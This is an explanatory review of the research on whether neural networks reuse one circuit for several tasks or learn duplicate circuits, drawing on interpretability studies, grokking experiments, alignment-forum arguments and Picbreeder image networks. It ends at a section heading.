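# When neural networks reuse one circuit for several tasks and when they duplicate it

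## What a circuit is, and what counts as reuse

A neural network reuses a circuit when it applies one learned computation to two or more tasks. It duplicates the circuit when it learns the same computation again, in separate weights, for another task. Both arrangements can produce identical outputs, so the outputs seldom reveal which one the network has learned. The difference shows when someone edits the network, because correcting a reused circuit affects every task that depends on it, whereas duplicated circuits must each be corrected separately.

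Researchers disagree about whether to expect reuse or duplication. The question bears on why networks generalise, meaning why they succeed on inputs that training never covered. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research into what happens inside networks, describes the idea that generalisation arises from shared computation as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning. On this hypothesis, a network can handle a new problem because it reuses computation it learned for earlier ones.

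### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from earlier neurons by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the error on a batch of examples, works out which small change to each weight would reduce it, and makes those changes. Nobody programs in a method for tasks such as adding numbers or checking grammar.

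Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, but the stream itself does no processing. Attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks do the processing. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP blocks contain ordinary neurons, often many thousands, and transform each token's stream separately. A component is one attention head or one whole MLP block.

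Components are convenient units because the architecture defines them, but they may not correspond to what the network computes. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined an image classifier neuron by neuron and described it in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. That direction is a particular combination of neurons, or sometimes a single neuron. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out a particular computation. For example, one circuit in the classifier detects cars by combining earlier features, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

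In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping it in a neuron of its own. Olah and colleagues named this superposition, which means storing more features or circuits than there are neurons, in overlapping directions. It works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. When they do, the features interfere somewhat.

### One adder or two

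A language model might need to add numbers written as digits ("2 + 5") and numbers written as words ("two plus five"). In one design, it has a single adder that works on an internal code for quantities. Each notation needs one translator into that code and another to convert the sum back. In the other design, the model has two adders, one that works directly on digits and one on words, and no translators.

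If an adder has 100 connections and each translator has 10, the shared design takes 100 + 4 × 10 = 140 connections and the duplicated design takes 2 × 100 = 200. If each translator has 30 connections instead, the shared design takes 220 and the duplicated design is smaller. With *A* connections per adder and *T* per translator, the shared design is smaller only when *A* + 4*T* < 2*A*, or 4*T* < *A*, meaning that the four translators together use fewer connections than a second adder. Addition of three-digit numbers might well meet that condition, while addition of single digits might not, because it requires only a hundred memorised sums. The count also changes if the model already has translators for some other purpose, such as spelling out numbers, because the shared design then needs no extra connections for them.

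A design is not more likely to be learned just because it is smaller. Both designs fit the training examples, so the choice between them depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes training favor one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Gradient descent does not minimize the number of connections. Many training runs do include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which discourages extra machinery, although a copy held in superposition may add less to the penalty than the count above suggests. Training must also be able to reach the shared design by small steps. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) suspect that this is the difficulty, because the same weights in a standard network have to both carry data to the right place and transform it, which makes simple routing to a common module hard to learn.

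The same problem arises in real models. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 language models the same additions and subtractions in digits and in English number words. Median accuracy was 87.4% on digits and 36.4% on words. The models could have a separate, poorly trained adder for words, or they could use one good adder for both notations but convert words poorly into the form it needs. Telling which is true requires evidence from inside the network.

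### What reuse is not

In the strict sense, reuse means that one learned computation serves two or more tasks, so changing it changes all of them. A duplicate is a second, separately learned set of weights that carries out the same computation for another task or context. Induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text, are a fairly clear case of reuse. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) cite them in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* as contributing to many kinds of tasks. The classifier that Olah and colleagues studied contains near-duplicates, with one pathway for dog heads facing left and a mirror-image pathway for dog heads facing right. The two run side by side over three layers before later neurons merge them.

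Two tasks may use the same component for different computations, which is easy to confuse with reuse. An MLP block holds thousands of neurons, and addition and grammar can use different ones. Even a single neuron can have several roles, like the one in the image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) object on these grounds to earlier studies that took shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm. A component may appear in two circuits because every task needs it, or because each task relies on a different feature inside it.

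Finding similar circuits in different networks also doesn't show how many copies of a computation any one network holds. Olah and colleagues use the term "universality" for separate training runs arriving at similar circuits, and they found curve detectors in several image classifiers with different architectures.

Two tasks can also share features but not the computation on them, which is harder to spot. Both notations might activate the same internal feature for "seven", after which one set of weights adds for digits and another for words. Csordás and colleagues compare units to wires, which two tasks can share even when the weights that perform the computation are separate. In the example above, a model with all four translators and two adders would need 240 connections, more than either of the cleaner designs, but gradient descent does not rule it out.

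Within a single task, a network may also have a backup circuit that does the same job on the same inputs, so the network can still produce the answer if the main circuit is damaged. This redundancy doesn't determine whether two tasks share anything, since both circuits might be used for digits as well as words.

Modularity is also distinct from reuse. A network is modular if it divides into parts with many connections inside them and few between them, or into parts with separable functions. The two-adder design can be perfectly modular and contain no reuse. A single adder might be spread across many layers, in superposition with many other computations, and both notations would still depend on it. Csordás and colleagues therefore test separately for specialisation, where different functions use different weights, and for reuse, where the same function uses the same weights wherever the network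 needs it. The standard networks in their experiments tended to specialise but did not reuse weights in this way.

### Four kinds of evidence

The most common evidence of reuse is that two tasks' circuits share parts. To find a circuit, researchers typically run a model on a clean prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and on a corrupted one, "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". They then copy one part's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, or estimate the effect of doing so, and measure how much the answer changes. The parts that change it most make up the circuit. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of parts in both by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 30 parts with 20 in common score 20/40, or 0.5.

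That number depends heavily on what counts as a part. The models that Li and Subramani examined have between 234 and 1,188 components but well over 200,000 MLP neurons, and circuits that share most of their components can have almost no neurons in common. Overlap also doesn't show what the shared parts do. De Varda and colleagues concede that their method shows which units two notations engage, but not what those units compute. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, classified the arithmetic pattern that each shared neuron responds to. In their main model, an average of 30.6% of the shared neurons received exactly the same labels for symbols, word problems and code, though partial agreement was well above chance.

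Low overlap can also mislead. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, warn that a few connections may account for much of the performance on several tasks, so a simple count would understate what the tasks share. They therefore also measure faithfulness, which is how well a circuit reproduces the model's performance when its connections are kept intact and all others are corrupted. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, had recommended this measure after finding that high overlap with a known circuit did not guarantee faithfulness. If the whole model scores *b* on clean prompts and *b*′ on corrupted ones, and the circuit alone scores *m*, faithfulness is (*m* − *b*′)/(*b* − *b*′), and a value of 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's performance. Kisako and colleagues apply one task's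 circuit to another task's prompts and measure how much performance remains.

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see which behaviour suffers. In cross-task ablation, researchers switch off the circuit for one task and test a different task. Csordás and colleagues used a version of this on small networks that had learned to compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. When they removed the weights that one network needed for *a* + *b*, its accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 20%, but its accuracy on *c* + *d* stayed at 94% because the network had learned a separate adder for each sum.

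When removing part of a model makes both tasks fail, the result is harder to interpret. The tasks may share a computation, or they may use separate computations that run in the same component. The intervention itself can also cause the failures. Hanna and colleagues note that setting activations to zero may push a model outside its normal range and break it even when the removed part was unimportant. Researchers guard against this by substituting average activations, or by removing an equally large random set of parts for comparison. Backup copies can lead to the reverse error of missing real sharing, because both tasks may still work after the model loses a circuit they both normally use.

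Transfer of learning is closer to what people usually want to know. The test is to train the model further on sums in digits and see whether sums in words improve. If the two notations share an adder, they should, because a reused module learns from the data of every task that uses it, as Csordás and colleagues observe. But a bad translator can block the improvement even when the adder is shared. Transfer can also occur without a shared adder: if the two notations share features for quantities, better features will help both adders. An improvement on words without further training on them is stronger evidence of a shared adder than learning them faster.

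Similarity of activations is easier to measure, but it is weaker evidence of reuse. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows why with a two-layer linear network, in which an input *x* produces hidden activations *h* = *W*₁*x* and an output *W*₂*W*₁*x*. Replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, for any invertible matrix *Q*, leaves the output unchanged because *Q*⁻¹ and *Q* cancel, but the hidden activations become *Qh*. Using this and related changes, Braun and colleagues arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without affecting the network's answers on its task. Identical activations can also feed different functions, since changing only *W*₂ can change the output while leaving *h* the same. *Representation biases* (2025) makes the same point about neuroscience, where correlated representations don't necessarily mean corresponding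 computations.

The freedom shrinks when the weights are as small as the task allows. Multiplying a number by weights of 2 and then 3 gives the same result as multiplying it by 1 and then 6, but the squares of the weights sum to 13 for the first pair and 37 for the second, so weight decay favours the first. Braun and colleagues prove that when the sum of squares is at its minimum, the training data alone determine how similar the hidden-layer activations are for any two inputs. Comparisons of activations may therefore be more reliable in networks trained to keep their weights small. Even in those networks, similar activations for "7" and "seven" would show only that the two inputs share a representation of quantity, which two separate addition circuits could both use.

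## The case that training merges duplicate circuits

Some researchers expect training to remove duplicates, even when a network has already learned them. Two posts from 2022 on the AI Alignment Forum, an online forum for safety research, set out the main reasons. Quintin Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, starts from the way gradient descent strengthens circuits. John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, starts from the number of weights that a solution needs. Together they support an argument with three premises:

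1. One general circuit can do the work of several narrow ones. Pope compares general circuits with "a functionally equivalent collection of shallow circuits", where "shallow" means narrow.
2. Training favours the general circuit. Pope's reason is that general circuits "receive more frequent SGD reinforcement" (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, uses random batches). Wentworth's is that training "implicitly selects for compactness", which favours "a smaller number of more general pieces".
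3. Training can get from the narrow circuits to the general one. In Pope's words, "the shallow circuits combine into slightly more general circuits", and these combine in turn.

If all three hold, a network that starts with separate adders for digits and words should end up with a single adder, given enough training. Pope thought the hypothesis "probably true" but had not tested it.

### Reinforcement by more examples

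Pope measures a circuit's generality by the number of training examples it gets right, regardless of how it performs on new ones. He illustrates this with a network that has to memorise two examples using attention heads. Each head has a query-key circuit, which determines the tokens it responds to, and an output-value circuit, which determines what it writes. The network could use two heads, each of which detects one input and writes its answer, or one head that detects either input and writes the matching answer. Both arrangements only memorise, and both would probably fail on new examples.

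When two examples share one head, both strengthen the same weights, so those weights are reinforced twice as often as they would be if each example had its own head. Pope adds that training on some examples tends to damage what a network learned from others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. While training on other examples damages a head, a shared head has two examples to repair it, and a head that serves a single example has only one.

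Suppose a network contains all three heads, two narrow and one shared, each starting at strength zero, and the score for a correct answer is the total strength of the heads that respond. Each time an example comes up, it adds 0.1 to every head that responds to it. After ten rounds of both examples, each narrow head has a strength of 1 and the shared head has 2. The score for each answer is 3, and a third of it still comes from a narrow head. As the network approaches certainty about the answers, the error shrinks and all three heads stop growing. More frequent reinforcement therefore makes the shared head contribute most of the score, but it doesn't remove the narrow heads. Pope suggests that weight decay and random variation between batches gradually do that.

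The shared circuit's advantage also depends on how the examples divide between the tasks. If 90% of the sums in the training data are written in digits and 10% in words, an adder for digits alone gets 90% of the reinforcement that a shared adder would get, and an adder for words alone gets 10%. Pope's argument therefore implies that a shared adder has a much larger advantage over the adder for words than over the adder for digits.

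Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues later proposed, in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, that language models generalise because shared gradients, meaning weight changes that improve predictions on several examples at once, lead to shared solutions. They report that this helps to explain how circuits emerge. If they are right, a network may build one shared circuit from the start instead of merging two finished ones.

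### The dispute over grokking

Pope's main evidence is grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found it in networks trained on small, artificially generated datasets. Many of these involve modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number *p*. Performance on unseen examples could stay near chance well after the network had fitted the training examples, then climb to perfect.

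Pope explains this as a long series of mergers. In multiplication modulo *p*, a circuit that only multiplies is right when the product is below *p*, and one that multiplies and then subtracts *p* is right for products from *p* to 2*p* − 1. Pope suggests that a network halfway through grokking holds many such partial rules, which then combine into the full one. In one of Power and colleagues' runs, accuracy on unseen examples began to rise at about step 30,000 and didn't level off until about step 800,000, which seemed to Pope too slow for a single switch.

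Rohin Shah, a safety researcher whose explanation Pope had criticised, replied in the comments. Shah thought that after memorising, the network changes more or less at random until it reaches the true rule, which training then strengthens. He argued that the slow rise was consistent with this, because a network that already gets its training examples right has very small errors, and so its weight changes are very small. He also argued that both explanations could account for the helpful effect of noise and weight decay. Shah suspected that modular arithmetic has only two solutions, memorisation and the true rule, with nothing in between to combine. But he thought that combining shallow circuits into general ones "probably is how most neural networks work", and that grokking was the exception.

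Shah proposed raising the learning rate (the size of each weight change) once grokking had begun. If small weight changes were the only obstacle, generalisation should speed up in proportion. Another commenter, Tom Lieberum, tried this on modular addition, and fivefold and tenfold increases did speed up generalisation. Pope answered that faster learning would fit either explanation. In his own runs, a fiftyfold increase helped, but a tenfold increase stopped the network from ever generalising fully. Lieberum then found that an increase never helped on a harder task with permutations, and that on modular division a fivefold increase midway destroyed the network's progress. Shah accepted that his prediction had failed. But nobody in the exchange had looked at the circuits, so the failure did not show that any had merged. Pope had suggested tracking, during training, how many outputs each neuron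 matters for, but acknowledged that this would not explain why general circuits had come to dominate.

### Compact solutions and general-purpose search

Wentworth argues that a solution that needs fewer weights leaves more of them free to take any value, so more settings of the weights implement it, and training is more likely to find one of them. This argument does not depend on how often a circuit gets reinforced.

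The two designs for addition show the size of the effect. Suppose that the weight of every connection a design uses must lie in the correct half of its range, and that all other weights can take any value. If each translator has 10 connections, the shared design needs 60 fewer connections than the duplicated one, so it fills 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) times as much of the space of possible weights. If each translator has 30, the shared design needs 20 more connections, and the duplicated design fills 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much of the space. The argument therefore favours reuse only when the translators need few connections.

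There is some reason to think that the volume of weight space a solution occupies affects how likely gradient descent is to find it, even though gradient descent does not sample at random from all the weights that fit the data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, which Pope cites, compares normally trained networks with networks whose weights were drawn at random until they fit the training set. The random networks generalised, and their predictions correlated strongly with those of the trained ones. This is evidence about behaviour, however, and networks that behave alike can contain different numbers of adders.

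Wentworth is most interested in the case of planning. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in any problem from a broad range and returns a plan that solves it. A network that contained such a process would reuse it for every goal, which is why some researchers hope to make a model safe by redirecting its search. Wentworth takes the core of the argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on networks that learn to optimise. According to the paper, a complex task requires many correct responses, and a procedure that works out each response when needed takes less space than a list of them all.

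Wentworth adds two reasons to expect one search process for all goals. The first is that search is recursive. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding routes from Los Angeles to places on the way, so a process that accepts any start and end point can solve its own subproblems. The second is that the shortcuts that make search fast tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with a full calendar should look for a free slot first, whether planning a shopping trip or a workout. General methods can also produce such shortcuts. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for instance, gives a straight-line distance that helps guide the search through it.

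Ivan Vendrov objects in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that a short program may be very slow. The shortest program for sorting a list, for example, may be one that shuffles it at random until it is in order. A network has a fixed amount of computation for each input, so any it uses for search is unavailable for a better direct response. Commenting on Wentworth's post, Vendrov found the points about shortcuts persuasive. He thought that recursion would favour search only in networks that feed their results back through the same weights. A standard transformer does not do this within a single pass, so each further round of search has to happen in a later layer with its own weights.

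Vendrov also rejected the premise about compactness, arguing that weight decay favours small weights even when they make the network's description longer. If ten neurons carry the same signal, reading all ten with a weight of 1 gives the same total as reading one with a weight of 10, but the squared weights sum to 10 instead of 100. Ignoring any penalty for the extra neurons themselves, weight decay therefore favours the version with more connections. He added that if most weights were free to vary, it should be possible to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, whereas in practice performance dropped sharply beyond a factor of about two.

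Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that the two kinds of simplicity might be nearly equivalent. Training tends to settle in regions where the error stays low when the weights change a little, and Bushnaq had calculations suggesting that these regions are broader when a network has fewer independent features. If weight decay limits how much information passes between parts of the network, it should reduce the number of features and so broaden the region. He also pointed out that a free direction may be a combination of many weights, in which case no single weight is free and none can be deleted, which weakens the point about GPT-3. But Bushnaq had not yet formalised the link to weight decay, and his group's experiments had penalised connections in other ways. Fewer features would also not guarantee fewer circuits, because two adders can use the same features as inputs.

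### From memorising to a rule

Grokking is also relevant to this disagreement because Vendrov cited it as a case of weight decay selecting a general algorithm. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed the inner workings of a one-layer transformer they had trained to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. The network memorised these pairs in about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, it gradually built a circuit that adds by rotating around a circle, but it still performed poorly on unseen pairs. Its performance on those pairs jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, their networks did not grok.

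In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain the switch by how efficient each circuit is. They call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores for the correct answers with small weights. A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because it has to store something more for every new example, while a rule stays equally efficient because it already covers the new examples. Above some critical dataset size, the rule is therefore more efficient and training shifts weight to it, though slowly, because the rule takes longer to learn.

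Varma and colleagues then confirmed a prediction of their explanation. They took networks that had learned modular addition from all 12,769 pairs and trained them further on a small subset. With few enough pairs, the networks went back to memorising and accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. This is hard to reconcile with Pope's argument, because the rule still gave the right answer to every example in the subset and so should have received the most reinforcement. The circuits' relative efficiency seems to have decided the outcome. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability research, still presents grokking as a competition between circuits of different efficiency.

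The theory has limits, and late generalisation alone is poor evidence of a merger. Power and colleagues also saw grokking without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues attribute to some other force with a similar effect. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, eliminated it on arithmetic, and traced it to the overall size of the weights. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking even in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to the data and has no separate circuits to merge.

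Even where circuits do compete, replacing memorised answers with a rule is different from merging two copies of a rule. The penalty for keeping a table of memorised sums in words grows with every sum added to the training data, and this growth is what defeats memorisation. The penalty for keeping a second adder is fixed, because the adder is already a rule that handles new sums. Its size depends on weight decay and on how much the two adders overlap in superposition. Nanda and colleagues also saw the rule form alongside the memorised answers, which then disappeared. They did not see the answers combine into the rule, as Pope's third premise would suggest.

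Varma and colleagues prove a theorem about circuits that give identical outputs, using a simplified model in which training can only strengthen or weaken whole circuits. If doubling a circuit's weights multiplies its output by four or more, as in a circuit with at least two layers, the most efficient circuit ends up producing all of the output. If the output grows more slowly, every circuit keeps producing some of it, and the more efficient ones produce more. But the theorem assumes that the circuits respond to the same training examples, so it applies to a main circuit and its backup. An adder for digits and an adder for words respond to different examples, so the theorem does not cover them. If training turned one of them off, the network could not answer that adder's sums until the other could take them over.

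The network that Nanda and colleagues studied also kept several versions of its rule. It places the numbers around a circle in five different orders, each with its own frequency, and adds by rotation in all five. Of its 512 neurons, 433 each closely fit just one frequency. All five versions remained after the memorised answers were gone, and removing any one of them hurts performance. This is because a single version only weakly separates the correct answer from the closest wrong one. Its score for an answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* follows cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), where *k* is the frequency. The correct answer scores 1, and the closest wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The closest wrong answer differs between versions, so adding their scores makes the correct answer stand out. These parallel circuits serve one task rather than two, but they show that weight decay can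 leave similar circuits in place when each reduces the error further.

In large language models, the shift to general behaviour may not be permanent. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training* (Wen, 2026) followed the open model OLMo3 32B through training. The model scored 81% on one test of generalisation after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen reports similar swings between memorised and general behaviour in other models and tests. The scores don't identify the circuits involved, but such quick reversals are hard to reconcile with a general circuit that has permanently absorbed the narrow ones.

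### Whether a simple solution has no copies

The compactness argument depends on the assumption that the simplest solution contains no copies. *Simple versus Short* questions this assumption using singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many settings of the weights behave alike. Bayesian learning gives each setting a probability based on how well it explains the data. In the simplest models, the theory's measure of complexity amounts to a count of the parameters in use. In networks, it also depends on how much harm a small change to each parameter does.

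The post gives the example of a computer program whose symbols are sometimes misread. If a single misreading spoils the answer, the loss might grow with the square of the error rate, so keeping the loss below 0.0001 would require an error rate below 0.01. If the program can correct a single misreading, the loss might grow with the fourth power, and the error rate would only need to be below 0.1. The second program tolerates a wider range of settings, so it counts as simpler even if the two are equally long. A program can get this tolerance by running the same computation several times and taking a majority vote.

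A program can repeat a computation without storing it twice, but a network that passes its input through the layers only once would need separate weights for each repetition, which would amount to backup copies. The post suggests backup heads, attention heads that take over when others fail, as a possible example in transformers. It cautions that nobody knows whether ordinary training has this preference. The comparison also holds length fixed, whereas a backup adds length, so it would have to reduce sensitivity enough to outweigh the extra weights. A second adder that never handles the first one's sums would not reduce sensitivity.

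*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* offers a different reason to expect several circuits. Gradient descent takes whatever step reduces the error now, so it should tend to collect small, easily learned circuits, even when a single more elegant solution exists. Two small circuits can be far easier to learn than one larger circuit with the same total number of parameters. Suppose the small circuits have 10 parameters each, the larger one has 20, and each parameter has two possible values. Finding the larger circuit by guesswork means searching about a million combinations. Finding the two small ones in turn means searching about two thousand, provided that each reduces the error by itself.

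The post tests this with a network trained on images that each combine a handwritten digit with a pattern. The digit and the pattern carried the same label, so either was enough to classify the image. The network learned to use both, at similar speeds. Disabling one circuit raised the whole network's error, but by far less than it raised that circuit's own error. The second circuit was worth learning because it reduced how often the network had to guess. If each circuit knows the answer to 90% of images and guesses on the rest, and their hard cases are unrelated, then both have to guess on only 1%. The post also reports that circuits in a network trained on modular addition formed one after another, but often in pairs or threes, which purely greedy learning would not predict.

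Greedy learning can sometimes favour reuse. If a model already has an adder for digits when sums in words are added to its training, learning two translators to connect word sums to that adder may be easier than learning a new one. The order of training could then determine whether a second adder forms. If the model has learned both adders and both work well, merging them would barely reduce the error on its training examples, so the pressure to merge would have to come from weight decay or another form of regularisation.

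## The case that ordinary training leaves duplicates

On the opposing view, training often leaves a network with several partial versions of one computation and never merges them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network splits one concept, such as how to add numbers, into disconnected pieces and uses different pieces in different contexts. "Entangled" means behaviours that should be independent affect each other, as when the neurons that change hair colour in an image generator also change the foliage in the background. The paper's ideal is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each concept and keeps unrelated concepts separate.

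Kumar and colleagues attribute the duplication mainly to the order of learning. A language model trains on arithmetic and calculus together from the start. Calculus requires some arithmetic, but the model's arithmetic is not yet good enough to build on, so the model tends to learn a separate set of arithmetic rules for calculus. Once both sets work, joining them would require a reorganisation that the researchers expect to be difficult, if it is possible at all.

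### Two networks that draw the same skull

The experiment uses small networks that each draw a single image. The network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel of a 256 × 256 grid produces the picture, which shows the network's output for every input. Each neuron's activation across the grid also forms a picture, and these pictures show how the network builds the image, neuron by neuron.

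The first networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and picked the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated and recombined the networks behind those images, sometimes adding neurons or connections. The search was open-ended, meaning it had no fixed target, and visitors could continue from images others had published. Kumar and colleagues studied the networks behind three of the resulting images: a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

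They rewrote each evolved network as an ordinary layered network that computes exactly the same function. They kept this architecture, replaced the weights with random ones, and used gradient descent to train the network to reproduce the image. Each run took 100,000 steps and used every pixel at each step. The architecture could represent the evolved solution, so gradient descent could in principle have found it. The trained networks reproduced the images almost perfectly.

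The evolved and trained networks looked very different inside. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained skull network, most neurons show irregular patchworks, and the two sides match only at the output, after 12 layers. The trained butterfly network generates the left and right wings separately.

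Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved skull network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. In the evolved apple network, changing one weight swings the stem. In the trained skull network, every weight they varied distorted the image in a meaningless way, and nearly all broke its symmetry.

The Picbreeder networks use an unusual mix of neurons, some of which make symmetry easy to express, so Kumar and colleagues repeated the training with standard neurons, and the disorder remained. They also considered whether the trained networks contained orderly features in directions that do not line up with single neurons. Redrawing each layer along the directions in which its activations varied most revealed only slightly more order. Varying groups of weights in random directions still produced meaningful changes in the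 evolved skull and meaningless ones in the trained skull.

### What the pictures establish

The experiment shows that gradient descent can fail to find a shared solution that fits in the network, but it is weaker evidence of duplicates. If the network had one clean mechanism for each half of the skull, changing a weight in one mechanism would alter only that half. The incoherent distortions are therefore better evidence of entanglement than of duplication. A direct test for copies would switch off the mechanism for one half and check whether the network could still draw the other, but Kumar and colleagues do not report one.

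The task also does little to favour reuse. The network is trained on every pixel, so it never has to generalise. In Pope's argument, weight decay removes narrow circuits, but the settings that Kumar and colleagues list don't include it. They acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might eventually learn that skulls are symmetrical. But it might just become more fractured as its error falls.

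The evolved networks also have an unusual history. Symmetry arose by chance in the skull's ancestors, long before any of them looked like a skull, and later generations inherited it. People tend to like symmetrical images, and they could keep breeding an image only if its variants were interesting, so their choices favoured networks in which small changes to the weights produce meaningful changes to the image, the property the experiment measured. The evolutionary algorithm alone does not seem to be enough to produce such networks. In earlier work cited by Kumar and colleagues, the same algorithm, given Picbreeder images as fixed targets, produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals.

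*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder, replacing the people who chose the images with vision-language models, which process both images and text. The resulting skull was cruder than the original. Its network was less fractured than those trained by gradient descent, but no single weight opened a mouth or an eye. This supports the idea that open-ended search helps, though human taste may have contributed some of the order in the original network.

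### Attempts to get order from gradient descent

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that gradient descent can produce more orderly features in networks with the right depth and connections. They trained a densely connected network, looked for pairs of neurons in the same layer with nearly identical activation pictures, removed one neuron from each pair, and trained the remaining network further. Repeating these steps reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left it with clearer, more symmetrical features. Other pruning methods did not improve the features in this way at the same network size.

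The original network therefore contained redundant neurons, but they were backups, because both neurons in a pair were active at the same pixels. This method would not pair a neuron for the left wing with its counterpart for the right wing, since they are active at different pixels.

Do and colleagues also argue that wide networks should usually be fractured because they have more places to put extra copies. For a task with *P* basic parts and a network with *L* layers of *W* neurons, they derive an upper limit on the share of good solutions that use one separate neuron for each part: *W*!/((*W* − *P*)! × *W*^(*PL*)). With three parts and two layers, the limit is 0.26% for six neurons per layer and 0.04% for twelve. Wentworth reaches the opposite conclusion, also by comparing volumes of weight space.

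The difference comes from the derivation's assumption that an extra copy leaves as much freedom in the weights as having no copy. Suppose instead that a copy requires ten weights to lie in the correct half of their range. Each placement of the copy then has only 1/1,024 of the volume, so solutions with the copy would be more common only if there were more than 1,024 possible placements. Counting placements is therefore not enough to determine which kind of solution is more common. In a small experiment with ten random starts for each network size, Do and colleagues did find fewer orderly solutions as width increased. They also found that training one network on three images destroyed the orderly features. This is some evidence against the hope that more data will unify them, though three different images have less in common than many images of skulls would.

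Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who co-wrote the original paper, also contributed to another attempt, *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026). It first reproduced the disordered butterfly, then added a second network that tried to compress the main network's activations. It penalised the main network for activations that the second network could not reconstruct. This produced more symmetrical features, though not on every run. One of the successful networks still had many redundant neurons, so orderly features do not guarantee a single copy. On division modulo 97, the fastest version of the method reduced the median time to grok from 98,000 steps to 8,000. Training used weight decay both with and without the method, so weight decay alone had left considerable room for improvement.

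### Forgetting as a test of shared structure

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the difference in internal structure affects later learning. One of their tasks is to compute |*x*|, the size of a number regardless of its sign. A simplified network for this computes

*y* = *c* × (*a* × max(0, *x*) + *b* × max(0, −*x*)),

with all three weights equal to 1. Weight *a* handles positive inputs, *b* handles negative inputs, and both use *c*. Now suppose that training on positive inputs alone lowers the slope from 1 to 0.25. If *a* and *c* change equally, both fall to 0.5. The slope for negative inputs also falls, to *bc* = 0.5, even though training included none. Training the slope back to 1 restores both sides.

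Lehman and Stanley repeated this cycle 20 times with larger networks and then measured the error on negative inputs. Networks they had built by hand to treat both sides symmetrically forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, but only when the slope changed in small steps. The advantage disappeared when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which did not fit the symmetry. In similar tests, Picbreeder networks forgot less than trained ones, and adding spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks made them forget more.

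These results show that disorder is harmful, but they don't show duplication. A network with two clean copies, one for each sign, would forget nothing, because training on positive inputs wouldn't change the copy for negative ones. The trained networks forgot because their two sides interfered with each other. Measuring the slopes halfway through the cycle could distinguish the two cases. When the slope for positive inputs is 0.25, the slope for negative inputs would be 0.5 in the simplified network above and still 1 in a network with two clean copies.

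### From images to language models

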